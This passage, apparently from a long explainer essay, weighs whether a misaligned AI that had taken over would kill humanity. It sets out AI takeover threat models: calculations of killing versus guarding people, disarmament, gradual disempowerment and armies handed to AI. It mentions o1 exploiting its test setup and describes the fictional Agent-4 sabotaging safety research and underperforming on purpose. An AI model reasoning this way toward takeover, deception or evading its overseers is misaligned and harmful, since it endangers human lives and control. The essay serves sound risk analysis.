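A commenter in the same thread replied that the AI could guard people using far less than a trillionth of its resources. It could keep several superintelligent police machines for every person, and these could also run the local machinery and help look after people. The commenter thought the machines would use little energy compared with human bodies, and that they would be copies of the robots and software the AI already used everywhere else.

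An AI that could use most of the Sun's energy would need only a tiny fraction of it to guard every person. Suppose each person has three guards, and each guard runs on 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Eight billion people would need 24 billion guards, which would use 2.4 trillion watts. That is roughly two-thirds of the electricity the world generates today, but only about one part in 160 trillion of the Sun's output.

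The commenter and Soares are therefore talking about AIs at different stages. An AI that had only just won a war on Earth would probably have far fewer than 24 billion robots to use as guards. It might watch people through their phones and cameras, but that alone wouldn't stop someone from building a rival. Killing people might take fewer resources and be more reliable than guarding them. Christiano accepts this in the thread, writing that weak AIs may find it hard to make sure people aren't a threat without killing them.

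Christiano thinks a much stronger AI could protect itself from people with a negligible share of its resources. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. The AI wouldn't need to kill anyone for its own safety. It might not even need to keep everyone under guard, because a rival with only the Earth's resources might be too small to matter.

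An AI between these extremes might capture a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The guards would then use about 1.4% of its energy. That is a noticeable share, but one the AI could spare, and whether it did would depend on how much it minded killing people.

Guards would also have to be reliable for a very long time. One participant in the discussion wasn't sure that guards could contain people for 10³⁶ years, a rough guess at how long life could last in the universe. In that time, a genius might work out how to build an AI without writing anything down, and find a hidden place to run it. This would worry an AI that never got stronger, but one that kept getting stronger would have less to fear from an escaped genius over time.

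The danger to people is therefore probably greatest while the AI is strong enough to beat them but not yet strong enough to ignore or guard them. An AI that expected this period to be short might prefer a temporary solution, such as seizing the chip plants and waiting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent, so they too would have reason to act early.

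### Why people would resist

If an AI no longer needs people's work, their only remaining leverage is their ability to harm it, and disarmament removes that too. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) studies how people fare as they lose leverage over a misaligned superintelligence. In its first case, people can impose credible sanctions on the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong for sanctions but must compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third it has no rivals, and in the last, which the paper calls the bleakest, it has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that disarmed people would remove their ability to impose sanctions, and by preventing rivals it would also remove the competition for what they produce.

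People would have to decide whether to trust the AI to spare them once they disarm. Suppose they care only about survival, think they have a 10% chance of winning a last fight, and expect everyone to die if they lose. They should then disarm if they think the AI is more than 10% likely to spare them. If they thought their chance of winning was 40%, they would need to be more than 40% confident that it would spare them. So people who are nearly beaten might agree to disarm even if they barely trust the AI, while people who are still strong would probably refuse.

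This gives the AI a reason to treat people who surrender early well, because others would then be less afraid to follow. But those others would know that this reason disappears once everyone has disarmed, so the AI now has the same commitment problem that people had in step 4.

Mohseni suggests that a device to enforce the AI's side of a deal is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage. Its terms would depend on how strong each side was at the time, and it would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever was enforcing it. It would therefore be a serious mistake for people to hand over their weapons before discussing guarantees. They might instead disarm in stages and get something in return at each one, such as control of part of the AI's power supply. But the AI wouldn't want people to still be able to switch it off at the end, and that is the guarantee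 they would most want to keep.

No government could surrender on behalf of everyone. If one person in 10,000 refused to disarm, the AI would face 800,000 opponents. Most of them would be harmless to it, but it might not know which ones could build a rival AI. Many people would also fight to keep governing themselves, even if they were sure they would survive disarmament.

### Germany, Japan and Ukraine

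Germany and Japan are the most encouraging examples of disarmament after a war. In 1945 the Allies occupied Germany, dissolved its armed forces, and set out to remove or control any industry that could supply a new war. In Japan, American forces oversaw the dismantling of the army and navy, and the constitution of 1947 renounced war and the keeping of armed forces. The occupiers also destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, which scientists used to study nuclear physics, in an attempt to control research as well as weapons. An AI might do the same to prevent a rival from emerging.

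Japan and West Germany became rich democracies, and neither stayed disarmed for long. Japan founded its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and West Germany had an army again in 1955. Although the victors had won a total war, they decided within about ten years that they would be safer if their former enemies had weapons.

The Allies' earlier attempt to disarm Germany had gone much worse. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men but left Germany with its government, its industry and many experienced officers. Germany broke the limits in secret, then openly from 1935, and invaded Poland in 1939. An AI could conclude that taking away weapons is not enough if people can make more and nobody is willing to stop them. A less drastic lesson is that the victors should have enforced the treaty when Germany first broke it.

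Ukraine shows what can happen to the side that gives up its weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to attack it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The agreement did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which uses historical analogies to think about superintelligence, argues that an agent with a decisive advantage can make formal checks practically irrelevant. The 1994 promise did not stop Russia, even though its advantage over Ukraine was smaller than that.

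The warheads might not have protected Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn the warheads into a working deterrent. Ukraine kept its army when it gave them up, and in 2022 it could get weapons from friendly countries. A fully disarmed humanity would have no army, and probably no powerful allies unless another AI took its side.

The German and Japanese cases are less encouraging than they look, because the Allies had reasons for generosity that a misaligned AI might lack. They wanted trading partners, many of them cared about the people they had defeated, and their voters wanted the soldiers home. As the Cold War began, the United States also wanted allies against the Soviet Union, which was a major reason both countries rearmed. An AI that didn't need people's labour, answered to no voters and had no rivals would have none of these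 reasons to give people back their power. An AI with a powerful rival might want human help, but it would have to be sure that people wouldn't change sides once armed.

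## Having disarmed people, would an AI kill them?

An AI that has disarmed people no longer needs to kill them in self-defence, though many may already have died in the fight. The AI's industry could still make the Earth unliveable for the survivors, or the AI could want something that involves killing them or changing them beyond recognition. Different things would protect people from each of these dangers. For example, an AI that cared about people very slightly might build them shelters before it overheated the planet, but that would hardly stop it from killing them in a war it feared losing.

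### What growth would do to the Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares bases his argument on an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." The AI's demand for energy is a bigger problem than its use for our atoms. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze in their shadow. Early energy would be especially valuable to an AI with plans in space, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach and an AI that leaves sooner can reach more of them.

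Christiano, replying under the same post, finds it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. A rough calculation (not Christiano's) shows how fast that could happen. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose the AI's industry started at today's level of energy use, doubled every year, and ran on nuclear fusion or power beamed from space. In a little over nine years, its waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the planet by about 6°C. About three years later, the waste heat would equal all the absorbed sunlight, and the warming would be close to 50°C. If the AI's machines could stand the heat, its only reason to stop would be concern for living things.

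Supporters of rapid AI development often answer, much as Tipler did, that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky attacked this answer in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He asks what it would cost an AI to leave a hole in its Dyson sphere so that sunlight could still reach us. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the Earth catches this fraction of the Sun's light:

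πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than half a billionth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 unless he has some reason to want you to have it, even though he would hardly notice the loss. He could pay for about 2.2 billion things at that price, but there are far more possible ways to spend $77, so even if he chose among them at random, he would be unlikely to choose yours.

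Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could leave us some sunlight if it wanted to, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one. The solar system is so large that being kind to us would take very little of its resources, but an AI that wanted nothing for people would not give up even that much.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all of the Sun's energy when a few gigawatts might be enough. He answers partly that if an AI escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count that as a failure and build another. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test's setup, started the program itself, and retrieved the hidden text from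 it. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort.

The o1 example seems to be weak evidence that an AI would build Dyson spheres, because working hard on an assigned task is very different from wanting unlimited energy. Yudkowsky has a better argument. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, it could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better with a little more energy, and one such want is enough to make it keep seeking more. But a critic can use the same reasoning, since one of the hundred might also be a wish for people to go on living.

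### What it would cost to spare people

Most of the billionth to a trillionth that Christiano thinks an AI could gain by killing people comes from saving time. Keeping the Earth fit for people would slow the AI's growth, probably by closer to a month than a year.

A simple model, again not Christiano's, shows why such a delay would lose an AI so little. Suppose the AI can spread outwards at a steady speed for ten billion years before everything else has moved out of reach. The volume it can fill grows with the cube of the time available, so starting a year late loses it about three parts in ten billion of that volume, and starting a month late loses it about one part in 40 billion.

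Greenblatt, in the notes published by Redwood Research, reaches similar figures and distinguishes several ways of sparing people. Avoiding catastrophic damage to the Earth would use the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would use less. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, known as uploads, would use the least, perhaps about a trillionth.

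Christiano argues that sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources that the usefulness of our atoms hardly matters. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would gladly spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Any preference an AI had about people, whether it wanted them alive or dead, would outweigh the resources it could gain by killing them. He thinks preferences tend to form messily, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. He could see putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not 10%.

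Only an AI that is patient and has no serious competitor would lose little by sparing people. Suppose an AI values everything 1% less for each month it has to wait. A month's delay would then lose it 1% of what it could achieve, ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have more reason to accept a deal with people and less reason to take over, since much of what it stood to gain would have lost its value by the time the takeover was complete.

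Competition gives an AI even more reason not to slow down to keep people alive. Suppose two AIs are fighting for control, and each one's industry doubles every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters for people, its industry ends up half the size of the other's, and it may lose everything. Christiano considers this kind of competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the strongest pressure to sacrifice people for speed would soon end.

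### Would slight care be enough?

Soares accepts that his post covers only an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He replies to Christiano that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes argued that a takeover would be evidence that developers had failed to give the AI real concern for people, because an AI with such concern probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out slight care. An AI could care too little about people to leave them in charge and still care enough to give up a billionth of its resources.

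Another reader objected to the way Christiano and Greenblatt count. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple buys peaches rather than filling 1% of the fruit bowl with apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked having people around might prefer the galaxy every time, however many galaxies it already had.

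Greenblatt answered that this describes a slight preference, and that care can work differently. Most people who care about others would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, and learning how much they could build there doesn't make them more willing. Greenblatt conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would behave as the reader fears, because it would have no reason to favour the beings already using the matter.

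So the dispute is partly about whether an AI would weigh people's lives against its other goals or follow a rule against killing them. An AI that weighs people against galaxies will probably choose the galaxies, but one that has learned not to kill existing people may spare them however much a galaxy is worth. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AI trained on human culture to learn something like this rule by default. The rule would give an AI a reason not to harm people who exist, though it would not lead the AI to create people if there were none.

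Our treatment of animals is a mixed precedent. People spend far more than a trillionth of their income on protecting wildlife, but they also kill tens of billions of farm animals every year. Many of them do care about animals but have a stronger preference for cheap meat.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason for doubt in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". That phrase can be read in many ways, most of them bad for people. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count worms as people and build a paradise for worms. The AI's other preferences would also interfere. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children,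 and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to improve it first.

Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations, not forecasts. The examples strongly support the claim that an AI that cared only slightly about people would not give them a good future. They give weaker support to the claim that people would die, because people survive in several of them. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as death. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but if it built an improved imitation of us, he would say it had killed us. Greenblatt also counts it as death if an AI rewires people into very different people without their informed consent, or uploads them against their will.

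Greenblatt thinks an AI without any concern for people might still spare them, because distant civilisations that care about beings like us might reward it for doing so. Soares doubts such a specific outcome is likely. He expects most versions of it, such as the AI selling stored copies of our minds to aliens, to involve a step that most people would call death.

### Deaths in the fight and deaths by design

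An AI's slight care for people would protect them much less during a takeover. An AI that is only just strong enough to win has a lot to lose by holding back. If killing many people raised its chance of success from 90% to 95%, sparing them would mean giving up 5% of everything it hoped to gain, which is 50 million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt therefore expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people. Killing could also continue after a victory, while the AI was still too weak to guard the survivors reliably. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs would add to the deaths without changing who ended up in charge.

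Even at this stage, an AI would have reasons to avoid killing. It may want human allies, and an attack that killed millions would unite people who might not otherwise notice the danger. In the discussion of the notes, Greenblatt mentions that coups often kill few people. That is only partly reassuring, because coup leaders usually want a working country to rule, whereas a self-sufficient AI would not need subjects.

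The remaining danger is an AI that wants something from people which they would not survive. Training exposes AI to enormous amounts of material about humans, which could give it distorted goals concerning them. For example, an AI that had learned to seek approval might rewire everyone's brains so that they always approved of it. Christiano adds that an AI might just not like people very much. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely, because an AI that thought carefully about what it wanted would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the eight billion people who happened to be alive.

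### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if a misaligned AI had already taken over, about 50% of people would die on average. He put the chance of extinction at about 25%, meaning that the takeover would lead to the death of every human within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the 15% |
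| A wish to harm or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The fight for power | 5%, if growth doesn't cause extinction | about 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average, including in extinction |

Every figure in the table is a personal judgement. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but the steps behind the figures are clear enough to check.

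For growth, Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, whether it cares about them itself or somebody else pays it. There is then about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, caught in a race or irrational. The chance that a slight motive exists and works is therefore

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

Greenblatt rounds this to 70%. It rises to about 75% after allowing for AIs that care much more than slightly and for AIs that don't want to grow quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that growth kills a large share of people.

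If the three causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction from all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That implies a 22% chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's rounded 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The result depends heavily on the 85% figure. The reader who thought a takeover would be evidence against care put the chance of even a slight motive at 10–15% at most. Using 15% gives 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%, so growth would kill a large share of people in nearly nine cases out of ten. Using Christiano's lowest figure, 50%, it would do so in about six out of ten. No experiment has measured this number. Tests on today's models can show what they do when asked to help or harm people, but not what a much more capable successor would still care about after taking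 over.

Under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction after a takeover 33% likely. Greenblatt later lowered the 50% to about a third, and then to about 20% in an edit. In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50%.

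These figures all assume a takeover, so none of them is the overall chance that AI will kill everyone. Someone who thought takeover was 20% likely and accepted Greenblatt's 25% would put the chance of extinction by this route at 5%.

### Does killing stop halfway?

John-Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, gave a very different distribution, expecting either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction, with little in between. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill about half the passengers, because that happens only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. Levin thinks an AI's abilities and intentions would similarly have to fall in a narrow range for it to kill about half of humanity.

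Levin also doubts that people would let heat from industry kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down while they work, but they can fail all at once, and deaths can then rise more than tenfold.

This argument is less convincing when the AI has already disarmed people. They would have little to fight with, so the AI would not need to exterminate them for its own safety. Levin anticipates this and argues that such a situation is unlikely, because the AI would have to care enough to disarm people without killing them but not enough to mind killing billions by accident. That seems right if the AI disarmed people gently out of concern for them. But it might also avoid bloodshed because that was the easier way to win,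 and care nothing about what happened to people afterwards.

Levin's numbers, which are also judgements, are these:

- 63% that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people.
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%.
- 29% that it kills everyone, or keeps only a tiny remnant alive in something like a zoo.

Unlike Greenblatt's, these cover all futures, including those without a takeover. Levin says that if there is a takeover, they imply that about 89% of people die on average. This works only on a particular assumption. If the cases in the middle kill half of humanity on average, the expected share is

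(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89%

The calculation leaves out the whole 63%, which assumes that no AI could take over while killing fewer than 1% of people. That assumption is a large part of what Levin and Greenblatt disagree about. If 29 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers with almost no deaths, the average would be 33 / 66, or 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure. The 29% estimate is also not quite a chance of extinction, because it includes the zoo.

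History offers some support for outcomes in the middle. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, which would put it in Levin's 8%, and the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe. Eight billion people spread over every continent are also less likely to share one fate than the passengers in a cabin. But neither the war nor the plague was the work of a single agent that could choose to continue until nobody was left.

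Levin and Greenblatt also expect AIs to fail in different ways. Much of Greenblatt's estimate concerns an AI that weighs how much sparing people would hinder its other aims. Levin points out that when current models defy people, they have often lapsed into a delusion or a malicious persona. An AI that failed in this way might kill people even if doing so ruined its own plans, so people would not be safe just because sparing them would hinder those plans very little.

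### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, rather than whether it would want to. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to wipe out. They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out.

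Much of the difficulty of causing human extinction comes from the number of people who would have to die. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. So an AI could kill almost everyone and still be far from causing extinction. This is a reason to doubt any forecast of extinction that rests only on billions of deaths.

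According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, both hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and keep operating without people. These requirements are demanding while people still run the world. An AI that had already disarmed humanity and no longer needed its labour would control the physical systems, could keep operating alone, and would have little left to hide.

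Vermeer also says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. His claim and Soares's argument seem to be about different situations; otherwise they would be hard to reconcile. The RAND team studied how an AI might exploit dangers that people already know about. Soares and Greenblatt worry about an AI economy that grows unopposed until the Earth is unfit for life. Such an AI could cause extinction without aiming for it, if it kept building and did not care enough to make room for people.

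In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argues that RAND's study uses the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill a whole population to gain control of it. In May 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI had similar control, it could cause extinction at its own pace.

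The rest of that occupation shows how much a disarmed people's fate depends on what the victor wants. The great majority of the Dutch survived. But the occupiers wanted the country's Jews dead, and with the Dutch army gone they murdered about 100,000 of them, nearly ninety times the number of people killed in the bombing of Rotterdam.

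## Could AI take control without a fight?

The six steps end in violence only if people and a misaligned AI come into conflict, and that may never happen. The AI might get more of what it wants by trading and obeying the law, and would then have little reason to disarm anyone. Or people might put it in charge of their armies and power stations because it runs them well, and later find they can't take back control. They would then have lost, without a battle, the means of resistance that they lose in step 5.

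### Why steal if you can earn?

Matthew Barnett favours developing AI quickly and works at a company that builds training environments for it. He thinks arguments like the six steps overlook lawful ways of getting what you want. Nearly everyone wants money, food and housing, but few people rob their neighbours to get them, because most do better by working and trading. People behave this way even though their goals differ enough to make criminal law necessary, and Barnett expects an AI whose goals differ from ours to do the same.

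A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* appeals to a view common among social scientists, that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate. The parties' values matter little here, because standard economic models already assume that people want different things.

A takeover may also fail, and each accomplice makes the plan more likely to leak. If each one has a 2% chance of exposing it, a plot with 50 accomplices has a 64% chance of being exposed, although copies of a single AI might keep secrets much better than that. An AI with exceptional skills could avoid these risks by selling its work and growing richer than everyone else.

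Barnett argues that people's weakness would also protect them. An AI could easily beat them but would gain little, because they would pose no threat to its position. Jeff Bezos doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker to stay powerful. But unlike that worker, who can't build a second Amazon, people who have built one superintelligence may be able to build another. The comparison works better if many powerful AIs already exist, because one more rival would then change little.

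Once people's labour was worth little, they would live on investments, pensions and government payments, as retired people do now. Governments could seize the savings of everyone over 80, but they don't, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. Barnett thinks AIs would reason similarly about seizing people's assets, since each model eventually becomes obsolete too.

Suppose ten AIs each own 9% of the world's wealth and people own the other 10%. If the AIs seize people's share and divide it equally, each goes from 9% to 10%. But if the theft weakens property rights so much that each AI then has more than a 10% chance of losing everything, each would do better to leave people alone. If people owned only 1%, a risk just above 1% would be enough to deter the AIs.

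This works only if the AIs see robbing people as a precedent for robbing AIs. American settlers took land from Native Americans for generations while their courts protected settlers' property from other settlers. Young voters also have a reason to protect the old, because they expect to be old one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. Barnett's point about obsolete models is a partial answer, because an AI that expects its successors to outclass it might want a rule that protects any owner who can no longer compete.

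### Wolves, bees and plankton

Biology offers more examples of unequal parties that don't destroy each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily among the monkeys. People protect bees because crops need pollination, mostly avoid jellyfish, and ignore plankton. On this argument, cooperation, avoidance and indifference are far more common in nature than extermination, so a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us.

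A more capable AI wouldn't necessarily have more reason to destroy people rather than avoid them, because greater ability reduces the resources needed for both. Suppose avoiding people takes 1 unit of an AI's resources a year, and destroying them would take 50 units in total. Destroying them saves resources only if the AI would otherwise have to avoid them for more than 50 years. If the AI becomes ten times as capable and both figures fall to a tenth, the threshold is still 50 years. But an AI that planned for thousands of years would save resources by destroying people, unless it could soon move somewhere they couldn't reach.

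Counting relationships between species can also mislead. Most plankton live where nobody wants to build anything. People living on land that an AI wants are more like orangutans whose forests became oil-palm plantations, and the biological argument includes the concession that human indifference has devastated many rainforest species. Bees may lose their protection if somebody invents a cheaper way to pollinate crops. People might also be able to build a rival to the AI, a threat that no bee or jellyfish poses to us.

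By this argument, even domestication would be acceptable, since pet cats don't have to spend energy finding food. A domesticated humanity would survive, perhaps in comfort, but would have no say in its own future. The argument is against step 6, but it assumes most of step 5 is true.

### When domination becomes cheap

Barnett acknowledges that his argument may fail for an AI vastly more powerful than everyone else combined, including other AIs. The share a purely self-interested AI would concede to people shrinks as its lead grows, as it does in Mohseni's model.

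He has pointed out that people might be far richer than they are today with 0.01% of the universe. That could be true once AIs have spread to other stars. But 0.01% of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, about the size of Connecticut. Housing eight billion people at Bangladesh's population density would take about 6 million square kilometres, 400 times as much. People would need a much larger share at the beginning, which is also when an expanding AI would value those resources most.

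Barnett mainly replies that no single AI is likely to become so powerful. Many AIs with different goals would need laws to protect them from one another, and people could benefit from the same laws. He doubts that all the AIs would unite against all of humanity. Critics answer that AIs strong enough to take over together could also agree on rules among themselves and leave people out.

Divisions among powerful groups haven't reliably protected weaker ones. Britain and France competed for Native American allies in the eighteenth century, but most of those allies still lost their land. The many AIs Barnett describes would make peace more likely, but people would still need to be useful to at least some of them or protected by their laws.

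Barnett also sees no good reason to expect the usual causes of war to arise between people and AI. Goldstein agrees with him that war is wasteful, but doubts that people and AIs could trust each other enough to avoid it.

Even a lasting peace might leave people with very little power. If AIs could own property, earned more than people and reinvested the profits, they could eventually own nearly everything through legal, voluntary sales, without people ever having agreed to that outcome.

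### How people could lose power by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. They note that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If either treats people badly enough, they can strike, leave or refuse to fight.

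Automation could make governments less dependent on their citizens. In 2024, income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of the United States government's revenue, most of it from wages. If machines did most of the work, the government might fund itself by taxing AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. Such a government loses much less if its citizens are poorly educated, sick or angry.

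A government with automated security forces would also depend less on soldiers. In 1917, troops in Petrograd mutinied after receiving orders to fire on demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Automated forces might not refuse such orders. Elections would then offer less protection, because a leader who ignored the result would have less to fear from the army.

Some people would see this coming and try to keep humans in important jobs, but they would fall behind competitors who didn't. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One lets AI run its industry, and its output doubles every year. The other requires human approval for major decisions, and its output doubles every two years. After ten years, the cautious country produces only about 3% of the combined total.

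Losses in one area also speed up losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for weaker rules and pay for media that make human oversight look old-fashioned. Weaker rules then increase their profits. AI can also act on bad incentives more efficiently than people do. For example, a company that makes money by keeping users hooked could use AI to get much better at it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. People could control a shrinking share of the world and still live better than they do today. But they might have no way to object if the economy stopped producing food or began to poison the air. In the worst case, they could no longer get what they need to survive, and extinction could follow without anyone planning it. Gallow and Thorstad's doubts about whether an AI would seek power therefore give little reason to dismiss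 this route to extinction.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that automation alone would take power from most people but not from everyone. Wages would disappear, but somebody would still own the machines and collect the profits. Governments could also tax whatever AIs earned. The few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AIs whether a race was about to cost them their power, and they would be few enough to agree to stop. So if developers had solved the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be, by the essay's estimate, about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

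This reply is good if AIs do what their owners want, but much weaker if they don't, as the essay accepts, because the owners would be relying on misaligned AIs for advice. Giving AIs property rights to keep the peace, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would also weaken the reply, since some of the profits would go to AIs.

People might also resist long before they had lost everything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. These scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and omit that people who feel threatened protest, organise and demand new laws. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden upheaval, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

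That makes a slow, quiet loss of control less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people would keep control or that the outcome would be peaceful. Early opposition could stop companies from deploying AI too widely. But if people waited until AI ran the power stations before trying to take them back, they could start the conflict described in the six steps, with less leverage than they had at the beginning.

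### How an army could change hands

People could hand control of their weapons, chip plants and infrastructure to AI through ordinary purchases. An army might first let AI aim its air defences, because waiting for an officer to approve each shot takes too long. Its rivals would do the same to keep up. AI might then take over drones, supplies and battle plans. Officers would still sign the orders but have no time to check them. Grid operators might hand over their controls because AI prevented more blackouts than they did, and chip companies might replace their last workers with AI to save money.

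People might still have an off switch at this point, but using it could shut down hospitals and ground the air force while neighbouring countries kept their AIs running. Suppose switching the AI off would kill 100,000 people, while leaving it on would carry a 1% chance of it killing a billion. On average, leaving it on would kill ten million people, a hundred times as many. But if a president switched it off, voters would see the 100,000 deaths and might never see proof that the danger was real, so a government could be too afraid to use the switch even when it should.

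This problem would get worse as people forgot how to do the work themselves. A country could slow this loss of skill by regularly running its grid and army without AI, but the drills would be expensive and would look wasteful as long as nothing went wrong.

Such a handover counts as a takeover if people didn't consent to it. An AI that got their army by deceiving them about its goals would have taken control without a fight. If they had understood its goals and still given it their army, they would have consented, however unwisely.

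### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a handover of this kind in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a misaligned AI called Agent-4, which secretly sabotages some of the company's safety research. The researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as though it had been doing them badly on purpose. But the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the scenario's "race" ending, the following happens.

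| Date | What the AIs do | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests | stop the project, if they recognise the danger |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises officials and gains their trust | probably still shut it down |
| 2028 | Agent-5 enters the military and directs people building robot factories | refuse the work, but few see a reason to |
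| 2029 | American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1 | very little, though most live in luxury |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills people with biological weapons, then hunts down survivors with drones | nothing |

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might still shut it down, so it mostly follows the rules and makes itself useful. Barnett expects a misaligned AI to behave this way, but in this story the good behaviour lasts only as long as Agent-5 needs people. The American and Chinese AIs also avoid a war by compromising, as he would predict, but they compromise with each other rather than with people, using a peace treaty that is supposed to benefit everyone as cover.

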